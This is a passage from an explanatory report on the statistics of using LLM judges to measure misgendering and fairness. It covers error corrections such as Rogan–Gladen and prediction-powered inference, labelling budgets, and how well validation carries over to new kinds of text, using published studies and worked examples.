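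The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate an interval for any of these measures. An analyst draws as many texts as the sample contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. If many texts concern the same person, it is safer to draw people instead of texts, since a judge may make the same mistake about one person repeatedly. The intervals for GPT-4 above are probably too narrow, because they treat every text as independent although the dataset covers only 30 people.

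A good overall result can also hide poor results for part of the data. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three LLM judges with a human consensus on how chatbots respond to people with psychosis. The overall kappa was 0.74, but it ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across the criteria. Agreement for a judge of misgendering could vary as much across pronoun sets, so the judge could have a high overall kappa and still mislabel most texts about people who use *xe*.

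Subramonian and colleagues report results this way, although they compared two automatic tests instead of a judge and humans. For *MISGENDERED*, they give a Matthews correlation and 95 per cent interval for each model and each of four pronouns. For OLMo-2 7B, the correlation was 0.18 for *she* (interval 0.11 to 0.25) and −0.03 for *xe* (interval −0.10 to 0.05). Only two of the 23 intervals were clearly above zero. One value is missing because the correlation is undefined when a model gets every item right on one of the tests, as Mixtral 8x22B did for *xe*.

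Comparing kappa across pronoun sets is fair only if misgendering is equally common in each. Otherwise, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity for every set could have a lower kappa for *xe* just because fewer of those texts contained misgendering. Researchers can avoid this by creating matched versions of each text that differ only in the pronouns, or by reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside kappa for each set.

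Each pronoun set also needs enough texts that contain misgendering. If a judge finds 16 of 20 cases for people who use *xe*, its sensitivity is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 58 to 92 per cent. With 160 of 200 cases, the interval runs from 74 to 85 per cent. At the prevalence in the X posts, a random sample would need about 2,900 texts per pronoun set to contain 200 cases, so researchers usually have to seek out or write extra examples. These raise the prevalence in the test set, so percent agreement, precision and kappa on that set will not match the judge's results in ordinary use.

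## How judge errors distort a misgendering rate

A developer who compares two models needs an accurate misgendering rate more than a correct label for every text, and a judge that labels more texts correctly can give a less accurate rate. If 100 of 1,000 texts misgender someone, a judge that misses 30 of these and wrongly flags 30 others agrees with the human labels on 94 per cent of texts and produces the correct rate, 10 per cent. A judge that misses none but wrongly flags 40 agrees on 96 per cent and produces a rate of 14 per cent.

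Only the difference between the two kinds of error affects the rate:

> reported rate − true rate = (false positives − false negatives) / number of texts

"True rate" here means the rate in the human labels. For GPT-4 on *MISGENDERMENDER*, the counts rebuilt in the previous section give these rates:

| | X posts | YouTube comments | LLM-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the human labels | 6.8% | 21.9% | 25.5% |
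| Rate that GPT-4 would report | 9.5% | 24.7% | 48.1% |
| False positives minus false negatives | 33 | 43 | 233 |
| Overstatement, relative to the human rate | 41% | 13% | 89% |

GPT-4 overstated the misgendering rates for X posts and YouTube comments by 2.8 percentage points each, but the error is proportionally much larger for the X posts because misgendering was rarer there.

A similar imbalance appears in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, whose judge also relabelled an older set of 7,838 texts. It matched 86.4 per cent of the human labels, but it labelled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and missed 299 that people had labelled hateful. The share of texts labelled hateful therefore rose by nearly six percentage points.

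A judge with high agreement can still distort a misgendering rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with agreement *r* can misstate a rate by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. If the true rate is 5 per cent and agreement is 95 per cent, the judge's measured rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. At that level of agreement, two models' rates must differ by more than 10 percentage points for agreement alone to guarantee the right ranking.

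### Why judges overstate low rates

A judge flags some texts correctly and others by mistake, so on average:

> reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 0.806 and a specificity of 0.631 on generated text. If those values stayed fixed, it would report the following:

| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% |
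| 25.5% | 48% |
| 50% | 59% |

Even with no misgendering, this judge would report a misgendering rate of 37 per cent. It would also understate improvement. If a developer halved the true rate from 10 to 5 per cent, the reported rate would fall by only two points, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel:

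> break-even rate = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

A judge overstates the misgendering rate when the true rate is below a break-even point, and understates it when the true rate is above that point. For GPT-4, the break-even point is 66 per cent on generated text and 16 per cent on X posts. Most models misgender people less often than that in ordinary use, so an uncorrected rate will usually be too high.

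### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Lee and colleagues apply to LLM judges. It starts from the equation for the reported rate, with the terms regrouped:

> reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

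Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For GPT-4 on generated text, the corrected rate is (0.481 + 0.631 − 1) / (0.806 + 0.631 − 1), or about 25.5 per cent before rounding. This matches the human rate, but the match isn't evidence that the method works, because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same texts.

The correction is useful for texts that people have not labelled. If the same judge flags 420 of 1,000 such texts, the corrected rate is 0.051 / 0.437, or about 12 per cent. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval, which allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity, runs from about 2 to 21 per cent here. Judging a million more texts would still leave the interval 14 points wide, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,032 human labels used to estimate sensitivity and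 specificity.

The interval is wide because the formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags texts at random. GPT-4's J on generated text was 0.44, so dividing by it more than doubles any error in the numerator.

Specificity matters most when misgendering is rare. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 8 per cent of texts, and in a test it correctly passed 190 of 200 texts that contained no misgendering. Its specificity is then 0.95 and the corrected rate is 3.5 per cent. But the 95 per cent interval for that specificity runs from 0.91 to 0.97, and across that interval the corrected rate ranges from zero to 6 per cent.

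### Error rates from the wrong texts

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new texts as on the human-labelled texts. In *MISGENDERMENDER*, GPT-4 labelled three kinds of text with different error rates, so this assumption does not hold across them. The table shows GPT-4's misgendering rate for each kind of text, corrected three times, once with each kind's error rates.

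| Texts | Human rate | Uncorrected | Corrected with rates from X | Corrected with rates from YouTube | Corrected with rates from generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts | 6.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 4.0% | −63% |
| YouTube comments | 21.9% | 24.7% | 28.3% | 21.9% | −28% |
| Generated text | 25.5% | 48.1% | 61.4% | 49.6% | 25.5% |

In all six mismatched cases, the corrected rate is further from the human rate than the uncorrected one, though only barely in one case. A developer who got a negative rate would know something was wrong, but one without human labels would have no reason to doubt a plausible rate like the 61.4 per cent for generated text.

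A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates, even on the same task. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Its specificity was 0.74 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 with Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 human labels, so part of the variation is due to chance.

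*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how differences in a judge's accuracy between models can reverse a comparison. Gemma 3 answered biology questions correctly 4.8 points more often than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), and its uncorrected labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Correcting with separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

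Biology was an extreme case, but the correction also failed in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. With shared error rates, Fiedler still got a gap of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. So finding no significant difference in a judge's error rates doesn't show that two models can share a correction.

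A judge's sensitivity could fall as the models it evaluates improve. If a new model stops using obviously wrong pronouns but still occasionally calls a man "girl", the remaining cases are harder to detect, and the judge's error rates measured on the old model's output would be too low for the new one. One response is to estimate the error rates separately for different kinds of text. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them vary across outputs. This helps only if people have labelled enough texts of each kind.

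### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels a large sample, people label a small random part of it, and the difference between the two on the small part corrects the judge's overall rate:

> estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate) on the small sample

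Suppose GPT-4 flags 4,130 of 10,000 generated texts, or 41.3 per cent. People then label another 200 texts drawn at random from the same output and find misgendering in 21 (10.5 per cent), while GPT-4 flags 83 (41.5 per cent). GPT-4's rate is 31 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 texts is 41.3 − 31.0, or 10.3 per cent.

This estimate has no systematic bias, however inaccurate the judge is, but it can be imprecise. In this example, its margin of error is about seven points. The 200 human labels alone give 10.5 per cent with a margin of about four points, so adding 10,000 judge labels made the estimate less precise.

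A later version, PPI++, solves this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

> estimate = human rate on the small sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

The estimate now comes from the human labels, and the judge's output adjusts it only if the judge flags an unusually high or low share of the small sample. The estimate uses only the human labels when the weight λ is 0 and matches the original method's when λ is 1. The best weight here is about 0.16, which makes the margin of error slightly smaller than with human labels alone.

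Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as the original method, and that the original method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. In their tests on chatbot comparisons, 90 per cent intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. For some comparisons, intervals based on the uncorrected judge never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

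Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that it still works when prevalence changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a developer measured GPT-4's overstatement as 22.6 points when the true rate was 25.5 per cent, and then tests a new model with a true rate of 5 per cent. GPT-4's labels give a rate of 39.1 per cent. Subtracting the old 22.6 points leaves 16.5 per cent, more than three times the true rate, while Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But a developer cannot know whether sensitivity and specificity have changed without labelling some of the new model's texts, and those labels can also serve as the small sample for PPI++.

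### How much human labelling a judge can save

The saving depends on how closely the judge's labels correlate with the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when the texts for human labelling are chosen at random, no unbiased method can make human labels worth more than this many times their number:

> maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

For yes-or-no labels, ρ is the same as the Matthews correlation. GPT-4's correlations with the human labels in *MISGENDERMENDER* therefore set these limits:

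| | X posts | YouTube comments | LLM-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews correlation | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Most that 100 human labels could be worth | 157 labels | 292 labels | 117 labels |

Even unlimited labels from GPT-4 as the judge could have reduced the human labelling needed by about two-thirds for YouTube comments but only about a seventh for generated text.

Dorner and colleagues also show that the gain cannot exceed a factor of two when the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the evaluated model's own score. For misgendering, that score is the share of texts that misgender nobody, which is also the accuracy of a program that never flags anything. The limit of two therefore applies to any judge that is no more accurate than such a program. If a model misgenders people in 2 per cent of texts, the judge must agree with the human labels more than 98 per cent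 of the time for the gain to exceed two. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the gain could be at most a factor of four.

The experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers used models from 2024 and earlier, and the gain stayed below two except when the strongest models judged a very weak one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. Better judges would raise the gain, but the limit is mathematical and applies to any generation of model.

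Newer judges have not removed the problem on difficult tasks. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to estimate a judge's error rates for the Rogan–Gladen correction with using the same number of labels to estimate the rate directly. On chatbot comparisons, the correction was not better with any of the seven judges, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, it was better even with GPT-4.1-mini.

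By their formula, the rarer the event, the more accurate the judge must be for the correction to beat human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent at a true rate of 50 per cent, and about 96 per cent at a true rate of 5 per cent.

Chen and colleagues' results can also look better than they are. The PPI++ intervals were far narrower than the Rogan–Gladen intervals, but no narrower than intervals computed from the human labels alone would have been. With 41 to 49 human labels per comparison, those would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

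Another approach is to use the judge only where it is likely to be right. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68 per cent of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons, and describes a classifier trained to predict which of GPT-5.2's labels people would agree with. A similar filter for misgendering might exclude texts that contain quotations or mention several people. People would still have to label a sample of the excluded texts, since the misgendering rate in them could be different.

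### False gaps between groups

Fairness studies often compare rates between groups, for example people who use *she* and people who use *xe*. If the judge makes more mistakes about one group, it can create a gap that does not exist. Suppose a model misgenders 10 per cent of both groups and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but it sometimes mistakes a correct *xe* for an error:

| | People who use *she* | People who use *xe* |
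|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Correct flags, as a share of all texts | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| False flags, as a share of all texts | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Reported rate | 10.8% | 18.0% |

With 1,000 texts per group, this 7.2-point gap would be highly statistically significant, and adding more texts would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Correcting both groups with the average specificity of 0.94 widens the false gap to 8.6 points, with corrected rates of 5.7 and 14.3 per cent. Correcting each group with its own specificity gives 10 per cent for both.

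Unequal errors can also hide a real gap. For example, the model might misgender 5 per cent of people who use *she* and 10 per cent of people who use *xe*. If the judge has a specificity of 0.99 for both groups, but a sensitivity of 0.90 for *she* and 0.50 for *xe*, the measured rates would be 5.5 and 5.9 per cent. The developer would then conclude that the model treats the groups almost equally.

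These figures are invented, and no published study appears to give a misgendering judge's sensitivity and specificity for each pronoun set. The closest evidence comes from the judge that Kotek and colleagues used to identify pronouns in rewritten texts. Its published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 540 rewrites masculine and 570 neutral, while human annotators labelled 598 masculine and 755 neutral. A study that relied on the judge alone would have found neutral pronouns only slightly more common than masculine ones, but by the human labels they were 26 per cent more common.

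### How many labels are needed

The number of human labels needed to estimate a sensitivity or specificity *s* with 95 per cent confidence is roughly:

> labels = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / margin²

Estimating a sensitivity near 0.90 to within five percentage points requires about 138 texts (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025), all of which must contain misgendering, because other texts provide no information about sensitivity. If 6.8 per cent of texts contain it, as in the X posts, people would have to label about 2,000 random texts to find that many. If only 1 per cent do, they would have to label nearly 14,000.

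Specificity is easier to measure because most texts contain no misgendering. About 1,800 such texts are enough to estimate a specificity near 0.95 to within one percentage point, so a random sample of 2,000 would nearly always provide enough. Checking for a false gap like the one above takes even fewer. With 200 correctly gendered texts per group, a difference between specificities of 0.98 and 0.90 would be statistically significant more than nine times out of ten.

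When the aim is an accurate overall rate, most of the labels should also go towards measuring specificity. For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10 per cent of texts, the true rate is about 6 per cent. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that the best mix for the Rogan–Gladen correction is then about 12 texts without misgendering for each text with it, which is close to the mix in a random sample. A test set in which half the texts contain misgendering would measure sensitivity well but leave the corrected rate less certain.

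### Oversampling and reweighting

Developers can find misgendering faster by labelling a larger share of the texts that probably contain it, then weighting the results to correct for the imbalance. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 texts, and people label a random 400 of the flagged texts and a random 400 of the other 9,000.

| | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 1,000 | 9,000 |
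| Texts that people label | 400 | 400 |
| Misgendering they find | 240 | 8 |
| Weight of each labelled text | 1,000 / 400 = 2.5 | 9,000 / 400 = 22.5 |
| Estimated misgendering in all texts | 600 | 180 |

The estimated rate is 780 in 10,000, or 7.8 per cent. Without weights, it would be 248 in 800, or 31 per cent. Weighting also lowers the judge's estimated sensitivity from 97 per cent (240 / 248) to 77 per cent (600 / 780) and raises its estimated specificity from 71 per cent to 96 per cent.

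The estimated rate has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 points for 800 texts chosen at random. The 800 labels therefore give about the same precision as roughly 1,600 random ones. Dorner and colleagues' limit does not rule this out, because it applies to texts chosen at random.

The estimate is least certain about the misgendering that the judge missed. Each of the eight cases found among the unflagged texts is weighted to represent 22.5 cases, and with so few, the judge's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 87 per cent. Labelling only the flagged texts would be worse, because it would provide no data on missed cases. A second detector, such as a pronoun-matching rule, can help by flagging some of the texts that the judge did not, so that people can label those at a higher rate too, with their own weight.

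Reweighting requires every text to have had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labelling. Methods that choose texts as results come in can also meet this condition, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent work that extends prediction-powered inference to them. Examples that a developer writes to test the judge have no such chance of selection, so they can reveal weaknesses but cannot help estimate the overall rate.

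*MISGENDERMENDER* oversampled posts found by searching for deadnames and did not weight its results to correct for this. For each public figure with a deadname, Hossain and colleagues collected 50 posts from X by searching for the person's current name and 50 by searching for the deadname. Posts that use a deadname are more likely to misgender, so the 6.8 per cent misgendering rate is probably higher than the rate among all posts about these people. Correcting the rate would require the total number of posts that matched each search, which the paper does not report.

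## When an automated judge of fairness can be trusted

Every method of correcting a judge's estimate of the misgendering rate needs some human labels, so developers must decide how much human labelling to keep. Some think a judge can replace annotators once it has passed a validation test. Others accept a judge only if a human-labelled sample is used to correct its results. Another concern is that using a judge makes it easy to leave out people affected by misgendering, when they should remain central to the evaluation.

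### Replacing annotators with a validated judge

Human annotators disagree with one another too, so it seems inconsistent to reject a judge that matches people about as well as they match each other. The judge in *Redirected, Not Removed* came close to that standard on stereotypes. Agreement was even higher in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a fairness benchmark that covers areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, chose the same label as a human annotator on 711 of 720 items, a kappa of 0.978.

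Judges also make larger studies possible. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* accepts some labelling error in exchange for far more labelled data. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), analysed 1.1 million private prompts, and using a judge meant fewer people had to read them. Judges also spare annotators from reading abuse.

The main objection to trusting an automated judge is that it repeats its mistakes. A majority vote among annotators removes many of their unrelated errors, but a judge that misreads *xe* may do so in every text about people who use that pronoun. Labelling more texts with the same judge won't reveal the problem.

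High agreement can also rest on a weak comparison. The annotator in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* was one of its authors, who did not see the judge's labels but knew the study's hypotheses. With only one annotator, there is no human–human agreement to compare with the judge–human agreement of 0.978, and the paper recommends repeating the check with several people. The judge made few errors, but they tended to overstate the rarest label, "marginalized", which it applied 78 times to the annotator's 73, or 7 per cent more often.

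Even with several annotators, comparing a judge with their combined rating can make it seem better than it is. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed with one another 91.6 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with their combined ratings 89.9 per cent of the time. On the more subjective measures, the judge did slightly better than the people.

### Correcting the judge with a human-labelled sample

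Corrections such as prediction-powered inference use human labels on a random sample to remove the judge's average error from the estimated rate, so nobody has to prove that the judge is as good as a person. Labeling a fresh sample can also reveal that the judge has become less accurate since an earlier validation, which covered only past texts.

Eloundou and colleagues suggest using human ratings to train a statistical model that predicts people's ratings from the judge's, but they did not try this.

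One objection is that labelling a new sample for every rate brings back much of the expense that the judge was meant to avoid. A weak judge, such as GPT-4 on generated text, offers little benefit in return.

A correction also changes only the overall rate. A corrected rate of 6 per cent doesn't show which texts misgender someone, so a developer who wants to remove those texts still depends on the judge's individual labels. A correction can't improve on the annotators' view of misgendering either. If they see nothing wrong with a model that avoids *xe*, the corrected rate won't include those cases.

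### Keeping affected people central

Subramonian and colleagues left LLM judges out of their study because they were comparing only methods already proposed for misgendering, because earlier work had found that models handle some pronouns worse than others, and because a judge "sidesteps the human-centered elements of evaluation". They left testing judges to future work and did not conclude that judges fail.

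Human involvement would still matter even if judges handled every pronoun equally well, because the people misgendering harms have a strong claim to decide what counts as misgendering. Testing a judge against majority labels measures only its agreement with most annotators, who may never have been misgendered.

People who read a model's output also notice problems that nobody defined in advance. The two experts in that study found models avoiding *xe*, which a judge that could answer only "misgendering" or "no misgendering" would not have reported.

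However, affected people can play a central role without labelling every text. They can write the definition, decide what belongs in a gender profile and settle disputed cases, while an automated judge does the routine labelling. Hossain and colleagues' survey suggests that many would welcome the help. Subramonian and colleagues themselves used a pronoun-matching program for most of their passages, which involves affected people no more than a judge would.

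A pronoun-matching program applies exactly the rule its developers wrote. Dividing the work between people and an LLM judge makes sense only if the judge also applies the definition it is given.

### Whether judges follow the definition

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges of unsafe requests, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with and without a written definition of "unsafe". The judges were about equally accurate either way, which suggests that they had already learned a similar definition in training.

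The researchers then changed the definition. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for help with self-harm. The judges should have changed more than 15 per cent of their labels on a set of prompts in four languages, but they changed only about 5 per cent on average.

When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but asked for category "1" or "2" without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many labels, so they had not simply misunderstood the rules. Most also correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. A judge's accuracy was not reliably related to how well it followed new definitions, so a high agreement score doesn't show that a judge will adapt to a new rule.

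Misgendering may be different, because a profile that lists *she* is more specific than a safety policy. Nobody appears to have run the same test on misgendering, though it would be easy. Suppose a man uses only *he* and a rewrite calls him "they". *MISGENDERMENDER* counts this as misgendering, while Kotek and colleagues allow it. A judge given each rule in turn should change its label. If it doesn't, it is probably applying its own definition.

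Judges may also rely on a profile more for some people than for others. Alloula and colleagues found that explaining recent slang and events raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, while explaining regional terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because most judges had already learned those terms. Similarly, a judge might use the profile for an unknown person like Robin Vale but rely on its training data for a celebrity, which would cause errors if the celebrity had changed pronouns since the judge was trained.

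### OpenAI's judge of stereotypes

Eloundou and colleagues provide a detailed test of a judge on another fairness property. They wanted to know whether a chatbot gives users more stereotyped answers depending on their names. For gender, the test works as follows:

1. The chatbot answers the same prompt twice, once for a user with a typically female name and once for a user with a typically male name.
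2. The judge, GPT-4o, reads both answers without being told which user received which. It decides whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.
3. The judge repeats the task with the answers in the opposite order, and the researchers average the results.
4. They subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

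The subtraction cancels out differences that arise by chance. If a chatbot suggests engineering or education projects at random, it will suggest education to the woman and engineering to the man in a quarter of the pairs, and the opposite in another quarter, so the difference is zero.

Subtracting one rate from the other also removes some of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 4 per cent of pairs, evenly split between the two directions, both rates rise by 2 points and the difference stays the same. Such errors remain in a misgendering rate, because there is no opposite of misgendering to subtract.

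In an earlier version, the researchers told the judge which group had received each answer, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, which is contradictory. Hiding the groups from the judge reduced the problem.

A misgendering judge could use a similar design. Without access to the profile, it would list the gendered words that refer to each person, and a program would then compare the list with the profile. However, the judge would lose a useful clue, because the fact that Robin uses *they* can help show whom "they" refers to.

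To validate the judge on gender, Eloundou and colleagues had crowd workers rate 50 pairs of answers, chosen to cover the full range of the judge's scores. They ran similar tests for race, comparing answers to users with typically white names with answers to users with typically Asian, Black or Hispanic names. In each test, half the workers came from each of the two groups being compared. Workers also compared the style of answers.

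| What the judge and people rated | Correlation with the average human rating | Ratings in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–white stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–white stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–white stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The correlation is the better measure, because many ratings were close to zero and their direction meant little.

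The result for gender supports using a validated judge, and it held for both female and male workers. The result for Hispanic names shows that the same judge can do badly on a related task. If these correlations held in a random sample, then under the limit proved by Dorner and colleagues, the judge could make 100 human ratings as informative as at most about 380 for gender, but only 113 for Hispanic–white stereotypes. Similarly, a good score on texts about people who use *she* would not show that a misgendering judge can handle *xe*.

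The best judge also depended on the group. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.82 on gender, slightly below GPT-4o, but 0.69 on Hispanic–white stereotypes, well above GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.62 on gender and 0.00 on Hispanic–white stereotypes.

These figures are uncertain because the samples were small. With 50 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the gender correlation runs from about 0.77 to 0.92. The correlation would probably be lower in ordinary chats, where harmful stereotypes are rare, than in a sample chosen to include extreme scores. The study covered only two genders, so it provides no evidence about non-binary people. The judges date from 2024, but OpenAI still uses the method and lists a First-Person Fairness Evaluation among the bias tests in its system card for GPT-5.6.

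### GenRes and the size of a gender gap

Two judges can both pass validation and still measure very different amounts of bias. *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) introduced GenRes, a benchmark in which models write stories about a man and a woman, such as a couple or two teammates. LLM judges assess which character has higher status, whether each has both strengths and weaknesses, and who the main character is.

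Two women and two men labelled 100 of the stories, following the same instructions as the judges. Xu and Wang measured the annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and compared each judge's labels with the majority label.

| Kappa | Higher status | Strengths and weaknesses | Main character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the four annotators | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
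| GLM-4-9B and the majority label | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-Small-24B and the majority label | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

Both judges came close to the annotators on status but fell well short on the main character. The highest kappa, 0.78, may be a mistake. Mistral's accuracy on that question was 0.80, so chance agreement would have to be below 10 per cent, whereas GLM's figures on the same question imply about 42 per cent.

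Xu and Wang conclude that the judges are suitable for "relative model comparison". Their results for status support this but also show why the judges are less suitable for measuring the size of a gap. For the stories in which the judge found a difference in status, the table shows the percentage in which men had higher status minus the percentage in which women did, so a negative number means that women had higher status more often.

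| Model that wrote the stories | Gap according to GLM | Gap according to Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.0 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.9 | −8.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −1.5 | −7.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −2.6 | −14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −3.9 | −21.8 |
| GPT-4o | −13.1 | −25.3 |

The judges ranked the six models in almost the same order, with only Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Janus changing places. But they disagree about whether the two Qwen models favour men or women and about which model is closest to equal treatment, and their figures for Gemini differ by 18 points. These differences may arise partly because each judge's figure leaves out the stories in which that judge found no difference in status.

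Other fairness studies also suggest that judges are better at ranking answers by bias than at measuring how biased each answer is. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), the judge's bias scores rose and fell with people's scores, but people used a narrower range, scoring mildly biased answers higher than the judge did and strongly biased answers lower.

*AccessEval* (2025), a test of disability bias, reports rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between three automated judges and people, and describes the judges as reliable. But a rank correlation cannot establish that the scores are right, because it would not change if a judge added two points to every score.

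### When a validation does not carry over

A change of writing style can make a validated judge less accurate. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless chatbot answers in different styles. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels gave every answer rewritten as a story the same label as before, but three of the four safety judges missed more of the harmful answers after this rewrite. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error rates, and the correct figure in both is 50 per cent.

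| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original style | Harmful answers missed, story style | Answers flagged, original style | Answers flagged, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 55% | 47% |
| LLaMA Guard | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 54% | 58% |

A chatbot that began writing in a more narrative style would seem much safer with HarmBench as the judge, even if it were no safer. WildGuard's accuracy fell by only two points while the number of missed answers rose from one to six, so accuracy alone hides the problem. These are small judges from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent.

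For misgendering, a tester could rewrite validated texts as stories, emails or lists without changing any gendered word or whom it refers to. The labels should stay the same.

A judge that ranks very different models correctly may still rank similar ones incorrectly. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic rankings of chatbots with a ranking based on user votes. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For a popular version of AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares chatbots' answers with those of a reference model, tau was 0.87 across all the chatbots but 0.20 for pairs less than two points apart.

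If ties are ignored, the judge and the users therefore agreed on the order of about 93 per cent of all pairs but only 60 per cent of the close ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Some decline is inevitable, because users' votes are also less certain when two chatbots are similar. The decline still matters because, according to Xu and colleagues, two points is a typical improvement in recent papers that use this test. A developer who wants to know whether a small change to a model has reduced misgendering also has to compare two similar models.

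Adding a second judge is not enough to detect these failures. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that judges can agree because they favor the same superficial features, and that giving them the same scoring criteria can inflate their agreement. If two judges checking for misgendering both mistook the pronoun *fae* for a noun, they would agree perfectly on the texts where they made that mistake.

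### Conditions for each use

The amount of human labelling should depend on how the developer will use the results, because a judge that is good enough for one purpose can be misleading for another.

| Use | Main risk | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging texts for review | The judge misses misgendering | All flagged texts and a random sample of the rest |
| Ranking models | The judge makes more mistakes about some models | A sample from each model, larger if the models are close |
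| Reporting a rate | False positives and false negatives don't balance | A random sample of the texts that the rate describes |
| Comparing groups | The judge makes more mistakes about some groups | A separate sample for each group |

**Flagging texts for review** is the easiest use to justify, because people make the final decision. Suppose 200 of 10,000 texts misgender someone, and a judge has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It flags 190 of the 200 texts and 980 others. Reviewers read 1,170 texts instead of 10,000, but never see the ten cases the judge missed. About five out of six flags are wrong, which is acceptable here because reviewers can reject them.

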